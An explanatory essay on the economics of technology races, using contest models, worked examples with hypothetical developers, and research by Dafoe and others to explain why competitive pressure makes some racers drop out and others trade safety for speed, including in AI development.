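# How competition in technology races makes some drop out and others give up safety to win

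## What a technology race is and what competitive pressure means

A technology race is a competition to develop a technology in which being ahead of rivals brings large gains. Firms race for patents and markets, and states race for weapons and other strategic technologies. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda written at the University of Oxford, defined a race by these gains from relative advantage. A developer that would gain just as much from coming second is not racing in this sense, however fast it works. Dafoe argued that actors in a race have strong reason to give up other things they value, such as safety, transparency and accountability, for a better chance of getting ahead. He worried in particular that very capable AI may need a great deal of caution before it can be deployed safely, and that racers will settle for too little.

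Dafoe widened the idea in two ways in his 2022 handbook chapter *AI Governance*. First, a race can start when actors perceive large gains from being ahead, even if they are mistaken. Second, competition in a high-stakes contest can lead decision makers to sacrifice anything that trades off against performance, not only safety. He also doubted the popular phrase "AI arms race", because most of the geopolitical activity he saw concerned supply chains, infrastructure and scientific capability, and little of it concerned weapons as such.

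The theory of technology races is older than the worry about AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, trace one line of it to models of patent races from 1979 and 1980, in which each firm decides once how much to invest. From 1983 on, economists modelled firms that watch each other's progress and respond, so a firm could leapfrog its rivals or become discouraged after falling behind. A related literature studies contests in general, where people put effort into winning a prize that not all of them can get. Political scientists had their own models of arms races. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied this kind of reasoning to AI developers who skimp on safety to finish first, and Dafoe then used his agenda to ask researchers to adapt the models of technology and arms races more widely. The AI models usually add a shared disaster, because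 one careless developer might ruin everybody, whereas the loser of a patent race loses its own investment.

### Two developers and a fixed budget

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each have a budget of 100 units to divide between speed and testing. Spending on speed raises performance, the part of a developer's capability or effort that counts towards winning. The prize is how much more the winner gets than the loser. If the market is worth 250 to the winner and 50 to the loser, the prize is 200. Testing represents the other goods, which are whatever a racer values apart from winning and can trade for a better chance of winning. Each unit of testing is worth exactly one unit to the developer that pays for it, for example in recalls avoided.

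With the budget fixed, a unit more of speed means a unit less of testing. This is the safety-performance tradeoff, the situation in which more safety means less performance in the race. It has an everyday commercial form, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes: a firm that delays a release for further tests risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. (Not all safety work is like this. Some testing makes the product better, and then there is nothing to trade.)

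Now suppose the race works like a raffle, so that each developer's chance of winning equals its share of all the spending on speed. Economists call a rule like this a contest success function. If both developers put 50 units into speed, each has an even chance. If Alder then moved one more unit from testing to speed, its chance would rise from 50 to about 50.5 percent. With a prize of 200 units, that increase is worth roughly one unit, which only makes up for the unit of testing Alder loses. The same is true for Birch. The pair of choices is therefore an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no racer gains by changing its own choice alone.

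Both developers would prefer that each put only 10 units into speed, because the odds would still be even and each would have 40 more units for testing. But from there, moving one more unit from testing to speed would raise Alder's chance of winning by more than two percentage points, a gain worth nearly five units. Birch could do the same, and both would end up back at 50.

Together they put 100 units into speed for a prize of 200. Dafoe reports the same fraction, one half, from the literature on two-player contests. He warns that a real geopolitical race could go worse, because leaders may be overconfident or may value winning for its own sake. Some races also have more than one equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and the risk of a shared disaster grows as the more capable firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. When that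 risk is moderate, racing at full speed and holding back are both equilibria, so the same two firms could end up in either.

Birch may also start from behind. Suppose its chips are older, so its spending on speed counts for only a quarter as much as Alder's. Alder is then the leader and Birch is the laggard. In the new equilibrium, each spends 32 on speed, and Alder wins four times in five.

### Four things people mean by "more competition"

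Competitive pressure is how strongly a racer's situation rewards moving resources into winning. It depends on the prize, the rivals, and the slope of the win probability, which is how much one more unit of performance or effort would raise the racer's chance of winning from its present position. Someone who says a race has become more competitive might mean that the prize has grown, more rivals have entered, the rivals have drawn closer together, or the chance of winning now responds more sharply to investment. In the raffle, these changes do not all have the same effect.

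| The race | Speed spending per developer | Speed spending in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal developers, prize of 200 | 50 | 100 |
| The prize grows to 300 | 75 | 150 |
| A third equal developer enters, prize of 200 | 44 | 133 |
| Two developers, Birch's spending counts a quarter | 32 | 64 |
| Two equal developers, chances respond more sharply | 75 | 150 |

The least disputed finding is that a larger prize increases effort. This holds in the raffle, in *Success functions in large contests* (2024), and in *Search Contests* (2026), a model in which players pay for random draws one at a time until they have a result good enough to stop.

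Adding a third developer to the raffle, by contrast, lowers what each one spends on speed, although total spending rises. In *Search Contests*, each player also searches less as competitors enter, but total spending stays the same as long as players may draw as often as they like. Vives (2008), in *Innovation and Competitive Pressure*, found that within one family of market models, adding firms tends to lower what each firm spends on cutting its costs, while making the firms' products closer substitutes raises it, provided that average demand for each product does not shrink.

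Yet Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) each shift a larger share of their resources from safety to speed as more firms join the race. The results probably differ because the disaster is shared. Dziuda explains, in an account of the work from UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it is in the market. In a crowded field, a firm's own caution therefore removes only a small part of the danger it faces.

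Whether more labs lead each lab to cut more corners depends on how the race is modelled. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each lab races harder when others join, if the industry's total danger at a given research effort stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds a fixed danger of its own, the labs may each slow down, though the overall risk still rises in Gan's calibrated cases. The claim that more labs means more corner-cutting by each lab therefore needs an argument for the particular kind of race it describes.

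In the raffle, closer rivals compete harder. As Birch catches up, both developers go from 32 to 50. In a 2018 agenda, Dafoe called it plausible and important that races grow more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but asked whether the conclusion is robust. Dafoe pointed to a model by Johannes Hörner in which the race is most intense when the racers are far apart.

The last factor is how strongly the win probability responds to speed spending. The last row of the table raises each developer's speed spending to the power of 1.5 before working out the shares, so a small edge over an equal rival adds 1.5 times as much to the chance of winning as it did before. Equal developers then put 75 into speed. In *Success functions in large contests*, the effect of extra noise, or luck, on effort depends on how the noise is distributed, so adding luck doesn't always relax a race and removing it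 doesn't always intensify one.

### Why one racer leaves and another commits more

The central claim about competition in technology races is that one and the same rise in pressure on the field can make one racer leave and another commit more. The sharper raffle shows how. Two equal developers respond to it by raising their speed spending from 50 to 75. Now put Birch back in the laggard's position, with Alder spending 32. Under the original rule, Birch's own 32 units bought a one-in-five chance of the prize, worth 40, so racing paid. Under the sharper rule 30 units buy a chance of about one in ten, worth 20. Spending the whole budget would buy a 41 percent chance, worth 82, at a cost of 100. No amount of speed earns back the testing it uses up, and Birch does best to stop. (Alder could then ease off, which might tempt Birch back in, so the story does not quite end there.)

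Economists found this pattern in ordinary markets well before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Relation between Competition and Innovation*, Schmutzler (2010) concluded that it is futile to look for one general relation between the two. Competition is more likely to raise investment by leaders than by laggards, and its effect on investment by firms far behind is robustly negative. In his model, tougher competition lowers the profit on each sale, which weakens the case for investing, but it also makes sales respond more strongly to a firm's efficiency. The extra sales are worth most to a firm with a wide profit margin, typically the leader. When the leader then invests more, the laggard often has even less reason to invest. In Boone's (2000) *Competitive Pressure*, a firm's response also depends on its efficiency relative to its opponents, and Boone classes firms as complacent, eager, struggling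 or faint.

These models describe firms that keep selling side by side, so a contest model is closer to a race with one big prize. *The effect of competition in contests* (2024) defines greater competition as shifting prize money from lower ranks to higher ones. In equilibrium, this shift lowers the expected prize for weaker contestants and raises it for stronger ones.

Whether a racer pushes on or quits depends on the slope at its position, not just on whether it leads or trails. A laggard that can still catch up may face a steep slope. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind, in a game where that option offered a way to catch up. By contrast, in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is not very capable uses a risky technology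 only if it draws level with the leader. Beliefs also affect what racers do. According to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a racer that overestimates its rival may overinvest in performance, and one that learns it is far behind may give up the prize.

### Leaving, spending more, and giving things up

A racer under pressure has three broad options: leave the race, increase its total effort, or keep the total the same and shift effort from other goods, such as safety, to winning.

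A dropout is a racer that stops competing for the prize, either by leaving or by cutting its effort to zero. Birch could drop out with little loss because its testing kept its full value after it quit. Other racers cannot quit so safely. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe gave the example of Japan, which by his account turned away from firearms for some two hundred years, until American steamships arrived in 1853 and it had to industrialise or submit. The risk of a shared disaster also makes quitting less attractive, because a firm that quits can still be harmed by a disaster that the remaining firms cause. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that beyond a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects to be harmed more than helped by achieving artificial general intelligence.

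Alder and Birch have fixed budgets and cannot raise their total effort, but real developers can borrow, hire and buy more chips. In the same model, extra resources always bring the expected arrival forward, but they can also make the outcome safer if few enough firms are racing, because a richer firm can spend more on both speed and safety. A racer can also lose safety without cutting its safety budget. Gan holds each lab's safety effort fixed, so extra computing power for research comes out of what the lab would otherwise use to serve customers. In this scenario, which is illustrative and not a forecast, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. Safety researchers therefore have less time to learn during that stretch.

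Dafoe's definition emphasizes the remaining response, moving effort away from other goods, which is harder to see from outside. A developer's research spending may rise because investors put in more money or because the testing team lost some of its staff, and the spending figure alone doesn't show which.

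## How the slope of the win probability sets the pressure

Alder stopped at 50 units of speed because one more unit would have earned it about as much as the unit of testing it gave up. Any racer that can divide its resources faces the same comparison. It gains by moving a unit into winning when

prize × slope of the win probability > what the unit is worth elsewhere.

A large prize is not enough to create competitive pressure. If an extra unit doesn't change a racer's chance of winning, the prize times the change in that chance is zero, however large the prize, and the racer has no reason to give up testing or anything else to gain that unit.

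The slope changes with the positions of both racers, so applying the rule requires a contest success function, which is a formula for each racer's chance of winning. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya liken these formulas to the production functions economists use for factories, but the output is a chance of winning, and a rival's effort reduces it. Economists have used contest success functions to study advertising, lawsuits, elections, wars and sport as well as patent races.

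### A curve that is steepest between equals

One common choice is the logistic function. If two racers have performance k1 and k2, the first wins with probability

p = e^(m k1) / (e^(m k1) + e^(m k2))

where e is about 2.718 and m is decisiveness, which sets how surely a small lead wins. Only the gap between k1 and k2 matters. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever anyone does. As m grows without limit, the racer with the higher performance becomes certain to win.

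The slope of this curve is m × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. The product p(1 − p) is largest, at one quarter, when the chances are even, so the slope there is m/4. At a 5 or 95 percent chance of winning, the product is 0.0475, and the slope is only 19 percent of its value at even chances.

Suppose that the prize is worth 100, m is 4, and a unit of resources kept in testing is worth 50. At parity the slope is 1, so a racer that moves a hundredth of a unit from testing to performance gains one percentage point, worth 1, and loses testing worth 0.5. For a racer with a 5 percent chance of winning, the slope is 0.19, so the same move gains only 0.19, less than the 0.5 it loses. The racer at parity therefore shifts resources and the distant one does not, although both want the same prize and value testing equally.

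These rates apply only to small shifts. With m = 4, a whole unit covers much of the curve. It raises a racer at parity to a 98 percent chance, a gain worth 48, slightly less than the 50 it costs. If its rival stays put, that racer does best to move a little less than half a unit. For a racer with a 5 percent chance, a whole unit crosses the steep middle of the curve and raises the chance to 74 percent, a gain worth 69. A laggard that would lose by any small step may therefore still profit from a larger one, provided that it can move at least a little over half a unit and the leader does not respond.

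Being behind can also push a competitor to take risks, which seriously qualifies the idea that laggards feel little pressure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that can only race towards artificial superintelligence or pause. For some combinations of risk and capability, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races because it sees a small opportunity to overtake a cautious leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cites earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when their chance of winning was low.

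Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that under the logistic function the slope is always the same for both racers, because p(1 − p) has the same value at 95 percent as at 5. A wide gap therefore reduces the pressure on the leader as much as on the laggard. If a leader keeps pushing after its rival has eased off, something other than the curve must explain it. Perhaps the leader values the prize more, or values testing less. In the markets that Schmutzler studied, the more efficient firm had such a reason to keep pushing, because it earned more on each extra sale.

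Hirshleifer used warfare to argue that the curve is steepest between equals. An army, he said, gains most by going from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. He cited a study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War in which the curve was steepest near equality, though not exactly at it. The same may not hold for research.

### Flat for everyone, or flat for one racer

A racer can face a flat curve because luck dominates the race or because the gap is wide. When luck dominates, m is low and the slope is small at every position, since it can never exceed m/4. If the prize times m/4 is less than what a unit is worth elsewhere, nobody shifts any units into the race. In Hirshleifer's example, which is right at this boundary, the prize is 100, decisiveness (m) is 0.04 and each unit of effort costs 1. The first unit of effort gains slightly less than it costs, so neither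 side spends anything and each has an even chance of winning.

When the gap is the cause, the win probability curve can be very steep where the rivals are even and almost flat at the laggard's position. The table keeps the prize at 100 and compares two equal rivals with a laggard 0.74 units behind, the gap that produced the 5 percent chance above.

| Decisiveness (m) | Worth of performance at parity, per unit | Laggard's chance of winning | Worth of performance to the laggard, per unit |
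|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 32% | 22 |
| 2 | 50 | 19% | 30 |
| 4 | 100 | 5% | 19 |
| 8 | 200 | 0.3% | 2 |

When rivals are equal, each doubling of decisiveness (m) doubles the pressure. For the laggard, the pressure rises a little as m increases and then collapses. Raising m from 2 to 8 makes a small gain in performance four times as valuable to equal rivals but nearly worthless to the laggard. If a unit of testing is still worth 50, the prize would have to be about 23 times as large before a small shift from testing to performance was worthwhile for the laggard at m = 8.

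What happens if the laggard catches up also depends on why the curve is flat. In a race dominated by luck, catching up changes little. In a decisive race with a wide gap, catching up puts both racers on the steepest part of the curve, so a calm race can turn intense even if the prize stays the same. An observer can't tell which kind of race it is just from seeing two developers take their time.

### The ratio form and the share of the prize used up

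The raffle between Alder and Birch belongs to the other main family of contest success functions, the ratio form, which economists associate with Gordon Tullock. A racer that spends x wins with probability

p = x^r / (the sum of x^r over all racers)

where r is decisiveness again, and r = 1 gives the plain raffle. Jia and colleagues point out that the two families are really one. If performance is the logarithm of spending, the logistic function turns into the ratio form. In practice this means that the logistic function rewards a lead of a given size, while the ratio form rewards a lead of a given percentage.

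Jia and colleagues also show how both forms can arise from luck when the better result wins. If each racer's result is its effort plus a certain kind of random disturbance, the logistic function follows. If luck multiplies effort instead, the ratio form can follow, and a higher r means less luck. The plain raffle involves a great deal of luck, equivalent to multiplying each racer's spending by a random factor that is about 22 times as large at the 90th percentile as at the 10th.

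The choice of form matters most for a racer that has spent little. Under the ratio form, as Hirshleifer noted, a racer that spends nothing is certain to lose to a rival that spends anything, whereas under the logistic function it keeps some chance. In the plain raffle, where r = 1, the first unit spent raises the chance of winning the most. Against a rival spending 50, the first unit adds nearly two percentage points and the fiftieth adds half a point. Once r exceeds 1, the curve starts flat and then steepens, reaching its steepest point somewhat short of parity. At r = 3, that point is where the racer has a one-in-three chance of winning. A low spender therefore has a weak incentive to spend more only if the race is decisive enough.

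The marginal rule now gives the amount each racer spends. The slope of the ratio form is r p(1 − p)/x. If a unit is worth 1 elsewhere, a racer stops where the prize V times this slope equals 1, which means that it spends

x = r V p(1 − p).

With n equal racers, each has a 1/n chance of winning, and the formula becomes r(n − 1)V/n². If Alder and Birch are equals, this gives 200 × ½ × ½ = 50. If Alder wins four times in five because Birch has older chips, the general formula gives 200 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32.

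Two equal racers with r = 1 therefore spend a quarter of the prize each and together use up half of it. This share is the same whatever the size of the prize, but only because each unit of effort costs as much as the last. *Success functions in large contests* works through a contest with rising costs, where the share grows with the prize, so one half is a poor guide to a race with enormous stakes.

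Spending rises in proportion to r. At r = 1.5, the two racers together spend three quarters of the prize's value. At r = 2, they spend all of it. Alder and Birch would each put their whole budget of 100 into speed for an even chance of winning 200, and neither would expect to gain anything. Above 2, the formula gives a spending level higher than each racer's chance is worth, so each would do better to spend nothing. But if both spend nothing, either could win the whole prize with a token amount, which the other would then have reason to outbid. The contest therefore has no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which each racer settles on a definite amount instead of choosing at random.

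The more racers there are, the lower the r at which they can no longer all stay in. A racer's expected winnings, pV, cover its spending of rVp(1 − p) only if its chance of winning, p, is at least 1 − 1/r. Equal racers each have a chance of 1/n, so they can all stay in only if r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two racers, 1.5 for three and about 1.1 for ten. Above that limit, some may withdraw and leave a stable race among the rest. With three racers and r = 1.8, for example, two can keep spending fixed amounts while the third stays out. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that even this is impossible once r exceeds 2. Two or more active racers would each need more than half of the total chance, which cannot happen, and a racer left alone would keep cutting its spending towards zero. Racers can still choose their spending at random, but *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021)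 shows that when r is 2 or more, their total spending equals the prize on average.

Racers can compete by taking on risk as well as by spending money. Dafoe considers a war of attrition in which two states keep raising the risk of disaster until one of them concedes. In a standard version, each state gives up on average a third of what the prize is worth to it. By this reckoning, if a leader thinks winning would improve on the present by as much as nuclear war would worsen it, that leader would be willing to race until the chance of nuclear war reached 33 percent.

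### Why more rivals can mean less effort from each

With ten equal racers in the plain raffle, each spends 9 percent of the prize, compared with 25 percent when there are two. Each added racer lowers the others' chances further below one half, where p(1 − p) is smaller and an extra unit of spending raises the chance of winning by less. Total spending still rises, from 50 percent of the prize to 90, because each added racer spends more than the others together cut.

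How the number of rivals affects effort depends on the distribution of luck. In *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, Ryvkin and Drugov (2020) found that for any prediction about this effect, on individual or total effort, some distribution of luck reverses it. In their model, a little extra effort matters only when a racer would otherwise have almost tied with its luckiest rival. With more rivals, the luckiest one has more extreme luck, so the value of extra effort depends on how often luck that extreme occurs. If every amount of luck within a range is equally likely, each racer's effort does not depend on the number of rivals.

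If luck has heavy tails, so that rare, extreme luck decides the outcome, even total effort can fall as more racers enter. Ryvkin and Drugov suggest that innovation is often like this, since most attempts fail and a few produce breakthroughs. A crowded race for a breakthrough might then draw less total effort than a smaller one. The evidence is thin, because they knew of only one experiment that had varied the distribution of luck, and it didn't include heavy-tailed distributions. Total effort rose with the number of players in all three versions of that experiment.

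### What makes the curve steep or flat in practice

Decisiveness (m) is hard to measure directly. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* proposes inferring it from how certain the people involved are about how to proceed. When researchers must search through many ideas for one that works, extra resources may achieve nothing, so m is low. When they are improving a known design, they have a good idea of what extra resources will achieve, so m is high. The same technology can move from one condition to the other as it matures.

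The paper's main illustration is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast accurately how much time remained, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project had cost 0.4 percent of the country's GDP. Spending rose as the path became clearer, as the marginal rule predicts. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which made winning far more valuable, so we can't tell how much of the rise in spending came from a steeper curve and how much from a larger prize.

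Markets can steepen the curve too. Hirshleifer noted that p can stand for a share of the prize as well as the chance of winning all of it. In a winner-take-all market, a slightly better product takes most of the sales, so a small edge in quality has a large effect on p. Such a market usually raises the prize as well. Roussel and colleagues model the slope and the prize separately. In their model, two states near parity both race unless they think losing control of a superintelligence would be very harmful. If the winner's advantage is smaller, a joint pause is stable even when they expect less harm. Moderate uncertainty about the technology also widens the range in which pausing is rational.

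AI developers' spending has to improve performance before it can help them win. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied that first step in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance on a broad knowledge test to training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. By their estimate, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69. This makes AI look like a race in which money reliably buys progress. The result also fits the ratio form better than the logistic one, at least when effort is measured in compute, because a given percentage increase in compute has the same effect on the odds of a correct answer at any scale.

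Yet individual models varied a lot, even after Mertens and colleagues allowed for compute, developer and release period. Models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Much of this variation is probably not luck, since developers build some models for special purposes and can train several and release the best. If it were all luck, and each developer had a single attempt, the race would be even noisier than a raffle, where the corresponding figure is 22. The true race is likely to be more decisive than this comparison implies, but nobody can work out m from a benchmark, because a better score is not the same as winning a market or gaining a strategic advantage.

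The second link is from performance to advantage. One difference Dafoe lists between AI and nuclear weapons is the strategic gradient, his term for how much strategic value a state gets from further development. He argues that the gradient for nuclear weapons levelled off once a state had thermonuclear weapons that could survive an attack and strike back, so a 300th warhead added little. He cited China, which had kept fewer than 300 for nearly six decades. China has since gone well beyond that number, so extra warheads may be worth more than he supposed.

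Dafoe suggests that AI may have a gradient that stays steep. A nuclear state with a secure deterrent could let a rival build more warheads and lose little. But if the value of AI keeps rising with capability, no developer or state reaches a point where it can safely stop, and the pressure to move resources into the race lasts as long as the rivals remain close.

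## Why some competitors drop out

The slope of the win probability determines how much a racer spends once it is racing, but it should race only if its expected winnings cover everything it spends. The simplest cases are contests decided in one round, where each racer chooses once and cannot react to the others' progress.

### Paying to take part

A racer could enter the raffle with a token amount, but most real races have a minimum stake. A firm may need a laboratory or a team of specialists before any further spending gives it a chance of winning. Suppose identical racers can each pay 5 to compete for a prize worth 100. They first decide whether to pay, then see how many others have paid, and then choose how much to spend in the ratio contest, where n racers each spend r(n − 1)V/n².

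In the plain raffle (r = 1), four racers can stay in. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning the prize of 100, which is worth 25, and spends 18.75. That leaves 6.25, enough to cover the entry cost. With five racers, each would have only 4 left, which is less than the entry cost, so the fifth stays out.

If the race becomes a little more decisive, with r = 1.2, all four racers would each spend 22.5 and have 2.5 left, which is half the entry cost, so one of them drops out. The other three now have better odds and gain more from an extra unit of spending, so each raises its spending to 26.7. At r = 1.5, three racers would spend the entire prize between them and have nothing left to cover the entry cost. Another one drops out, and the last two spend 37.5 each.

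| Decisiveness (r) | Racers that stay | Spending by each | Spending in total | Left for testing by each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 21.25 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 26.7 | 80 | 13.3 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 37.5 | 75 | 2.5 |

The last column assumes that each racer has 40 units, on top of the entry cost, to divide between speed and testing. An observer who followed only total spending would think that almost nothing had happened. Yet half the racers have gone, and each of the remaining two spends twice as much on speed and has hardly anything left for testing. (Between these values of r the total moves between about 64 and 85, because it falls whenever a racer leaves and then climbs again.)

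Spending escalates partly because racers drop out. When r goes from 1 to 1.2, each remaining racer spends about 7.9 more. The steeper curve accounts for 3.75 of that increase, and the fourth racer's departure accounts for the rest. The last two racers also benefit from the fiercer race. Each expects to make 7.5 after the entry cost, compared with 1.25 when there were four.

A larger prize, by contrast, lets more racers take part. If the prize doubles to 200 while r stays at 1, six racers can take part, and each spends 27.8. A higher entry cost reduces the number. At a cost of 20 and the original prize, only two can take part, and each spends 25. Each racer spends more in both cases, so the number of racers alone is a poor guide to how hard they are competing.

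The entry cost drives racers out only if they can still avoid paying it. If all four had already paid their 5 when r rose to 1.2, each would expect 2.5 from carrying on, and none would leave. The example therefore fits best where the cost recurs, such as when every new generation of a technology needs a new factory.

### When progress costs one racer more

Because the racers in that example are identical, the model cannot predict which of them leaves. With unequal racers it can. Set the entry cost aside, keep the plain raffle, and let each racer have its own unit cost, meaning what it pays for one unit of performance. A racer among k active ones stays only if

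(k − 1) × its own unit cost < the sum of all k unit costs.

The condition for joining the race follows from the marginal rule. In the raffle, one more unit of performance is worth V(1 − p)/X to a racer, where p is its chance of winning and X is everyone's total performance. Each active racer adds performance until this value equals its unit cost. Summing over the k active racers, whose chances sum to one, gives V(k − 1)/X = the sum of their unit costs. A racer's first unit is worth about V/X, so it joins only if its unit cost is less than V/X, which equals the sum of the active racers' unit costs divided by k − 1.

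Suppose that Cedar joins the race. Alder and Cedar each have a unit cost of 1, and Birch has a unit cost of 1.8. Birch only just stays in, because twice its cost, 3.6, is slightly less than the sum of the three costs, 3.8. With a prize of 100, it spends about 5 for a 5 percent chance of winning. Its expected gain is roughly a quarter of a unit, so an entry cost of 1 would drive it out.

If Birch's unit cost is 3, the three competitors' unit costs add up to 5. That is less than twice Birch's cost, which is 6, so Birch drops out. Without Birch, Alder and Cedar produce a total of 50 units. A first unit from Birch would cost 3 but give it only about a 2 percent chance of winning, which is worth 2. Birch therefore competes only if its unit cost is below 2.

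The prize does not appear in the condition. If it rose to 1,000, Alder and Cedar would together produce 500 units, and Birch's first unit would give it a 0.2 percent chance of winning, still worth 2. So raising the prize for everybody does not bring back a high-cost racer, at least if taking part has no fixed cost. Raising it for Birch alone would bring Birch back, because a racer with a unit cost of 3 and a prize worth 300 to it behaves like one with a unit cost of 1 and a prize of 100. A poor state that dreads losing may therefore stay in a race that a firm with the same costs would leave.

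Whether a weaker competitor drops out depends heavily on how many strong rivals it faces. Against Alder alone, Birch never leaves a plain raffle, however high its costs, because its unit cost is always less than the sum of the two competitors' unit costs. That is why Birch could keep racing when its chips counted only a quarter as much as Alder's, which is equivalent to a unit cost of 4. Against two rivals with equal costs, Birch must leave once its unit cost is double theirs. Against ten, it must leave once its unit cost is just over 11 percent higher than theirs. In a crowded race of this kind, the weaker competitors therefore drop out, leaving a group of near equals for whom the slope is comparatively steep.

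A racer can also drop out because a rival improves. If Alder finds a method that halves its unit cost to 0.5, the sum falls from 3.8 to 3.3, and Birch, whose unit cost is still 1.8, drops out.

Birch's exit hardly changes what the others spend, though. Alder and Cedar each spend 24.9 when Birch is a marginal competitor and 25 after it leaves. Spending rose noticeably in the entry-cost example, where the racer that left was an equal, but Birch was spending only 5 units. If leaders escalate just after a weak rival quits, something else has probably changed too.

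### When the highest bid always wins

As decisiveness grows without limit, the ratio contest turns into an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays what they bid and the highest bidder is certain to win. Suppose there are two bidders, and winning is worth 100 to one and 60 to the other, weaker bidder.

As in a ratio contest with r above 2, no pair of fixed bids can last, so in equilibrium both bidders choose at random.

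The weaker bidder stays out 40 percent of the time. It will never bid more than 60, so the stronger bidder can secure the prize by bidding just over 60 and keep about 40. The stronger bidder would bid less only if that also earned 40 on average. A bid just above zero costs almost nothing and wins only when the weaker bidder stays out, so to earn 40 on average from a prize of 100, it must win 40 percent of the time.

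When the weaker bidder competes, it is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 60. The stronger bidder always competes and chooses its bid in the same way. Overall, the weaker bidder wins three times in ten. That chance is worth 18 to it, but it also spends 18 on average, so on average it gains nothing from the contest.

In a plain raffle with the same two valuations, the stronger bidder would spend 23.4 and the weaker one 14.1. Making the contest as decisive as possible raises the stronger bidder's average bid to 30. The weaker bidder then bids nothing two times in five, and otherwise bids 30 on average, about twice what it would have spent in the raffle. The same pressure therefore makes the same competitor sometimes drop out and sometimes escalate.

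Since real firms don't decide at random whether to compete, a more natural reading is that outsiders and rivals can't predict what a firm in the weaker position will do, and that across many such races some of these firms give up while others fight hard.

How hard the bidders compete still depends on the gap between their valuations. If the prize were worth 100 to both, neither would stay out, and each would bid 50 on average, together spending the prize's full value. If it were worth only 20 to the weaker bidder, that bidder would stay out 80 percent of the time, and the stronger one would bid just 10 on average. A competitor may therefore drop out often even when the leader is under little pressure. A third bidder with a valuation of 40 would never compete against the original pair, because any bid high enough to give it a decent chance would cost more than the chance was worth. In an extremely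 decisive race among several unequal competitors, only the top two compete.

### Contests that last until someone concedes

In a war of attrition, competitors keep taking losses until all but one drop out. The model describes firms that sell below cost while each waits for the other to close, as well as states in a crisis. It resembles an all-pay auction in which each side's bid is the point at which it plans to give up, except that the winner pays only as much as the last rival to drop out, because the contest ends there.

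Dafoe used this model to estimate that rivals might accept a 33 percent chance of nuclear war. The one-third comes from standard assumptions that the prize is worth between 0 and 100 to each side, with every amount equally likely, and that each side knows only its own figure. The prize is then worth 50 on average, and in equilibrium each side gives up an average of 16.7, a third of that.

The 33 percent is thus an average, which individual contests can exceed. Some contests end almost at once because one side cares little about the prize. Others last a long time. A side that values the prize at 90 would plan to hold out until its losses reached 140, because at each moment it ignores what it has already lost and considers only whether waiting a little longer is worthwhile, given that the rival may be about to give up.

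The estimate also depends on what the rivals know about each other. If both know that the prize is worth the same to each of them, there is an equilibrium in which each side gives up the equivalent of half the prize's value on average, and Dafoe's conversion would then give a risk of 50 percent. In another equilibrium of the same contest, one side concedes immediately because it expects the other never to concede, and the risk is close to zero. Dafoe offers the model as a starting point, and it is hard to use it for more than that when plausible changes move the estimate from near zero to 50 percent.

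Dafoe has other reasons besides overconfidence to expect worse from real races. Leaders may be new to the situation and may not understand it. He repeats an economists' joke that the quick way to raise 100 dollars is to hold an all-pay auction for 10 dollars. All but one of the participants would do best not to bid, but some will not realise this and will bid more and more. Leaders can also lose more by backing down than the thing in dispute is worth, if national honour or the survival of the regime is at stake. Dafoe therefore argues that making it easier for leaders to leave the race should lower the risk, though by less than one might hope, because the rival may become more ambitious in response.

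### Dropouts and workaholics in the laboratory

In experiments, people split more sharply than theory predicts into those who give up and those who strain to win. Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, ran laboratory contests to test a theory of how an organiser should divide the prize money. In the theory, effort rises smoothly with ability. Average behaviour fitted the theory well, but individual behaviour did not. Low-ability participants dropped out, making little or no effort, while high-ability participants worked harder than they should have. These errors largely cancelled out in the averages, as the exits and the extra spending did in the entry-cost example.

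Müller and Schotter could explain the split by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. This one trait can push people in opposite directions. In a made-up example where losses count double, a weak contestant can spend 20 for a 30 percent chance of winning 100. That gains 10 on average but feels like a loss of 4, so the contestant stays out. A strong contestant can spend 20 for an 80 percent chance or 30 for a 90 percent chance. Both options gain 60 on average, but they feel like gains of 56 and 57, so the strong contestant spends more to reduce the chance of losing.

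Larger groups can also discourage weaker contestants, even when the share of winners stays the same. *Grading on a Curve, and other Effects of Group Size* (Andreoni and Brownback, 2014) compared all-pay auctions with two bidders and one prize to all-pay auctions with 20 bidders and ten prizes. Half the bidders win in both, but low-skilled bidders made less effort in the larger auctions. This is probably because a weak bidder in a pair may happen to face someone even weaker, whereas such luck averages out in a group of 20.

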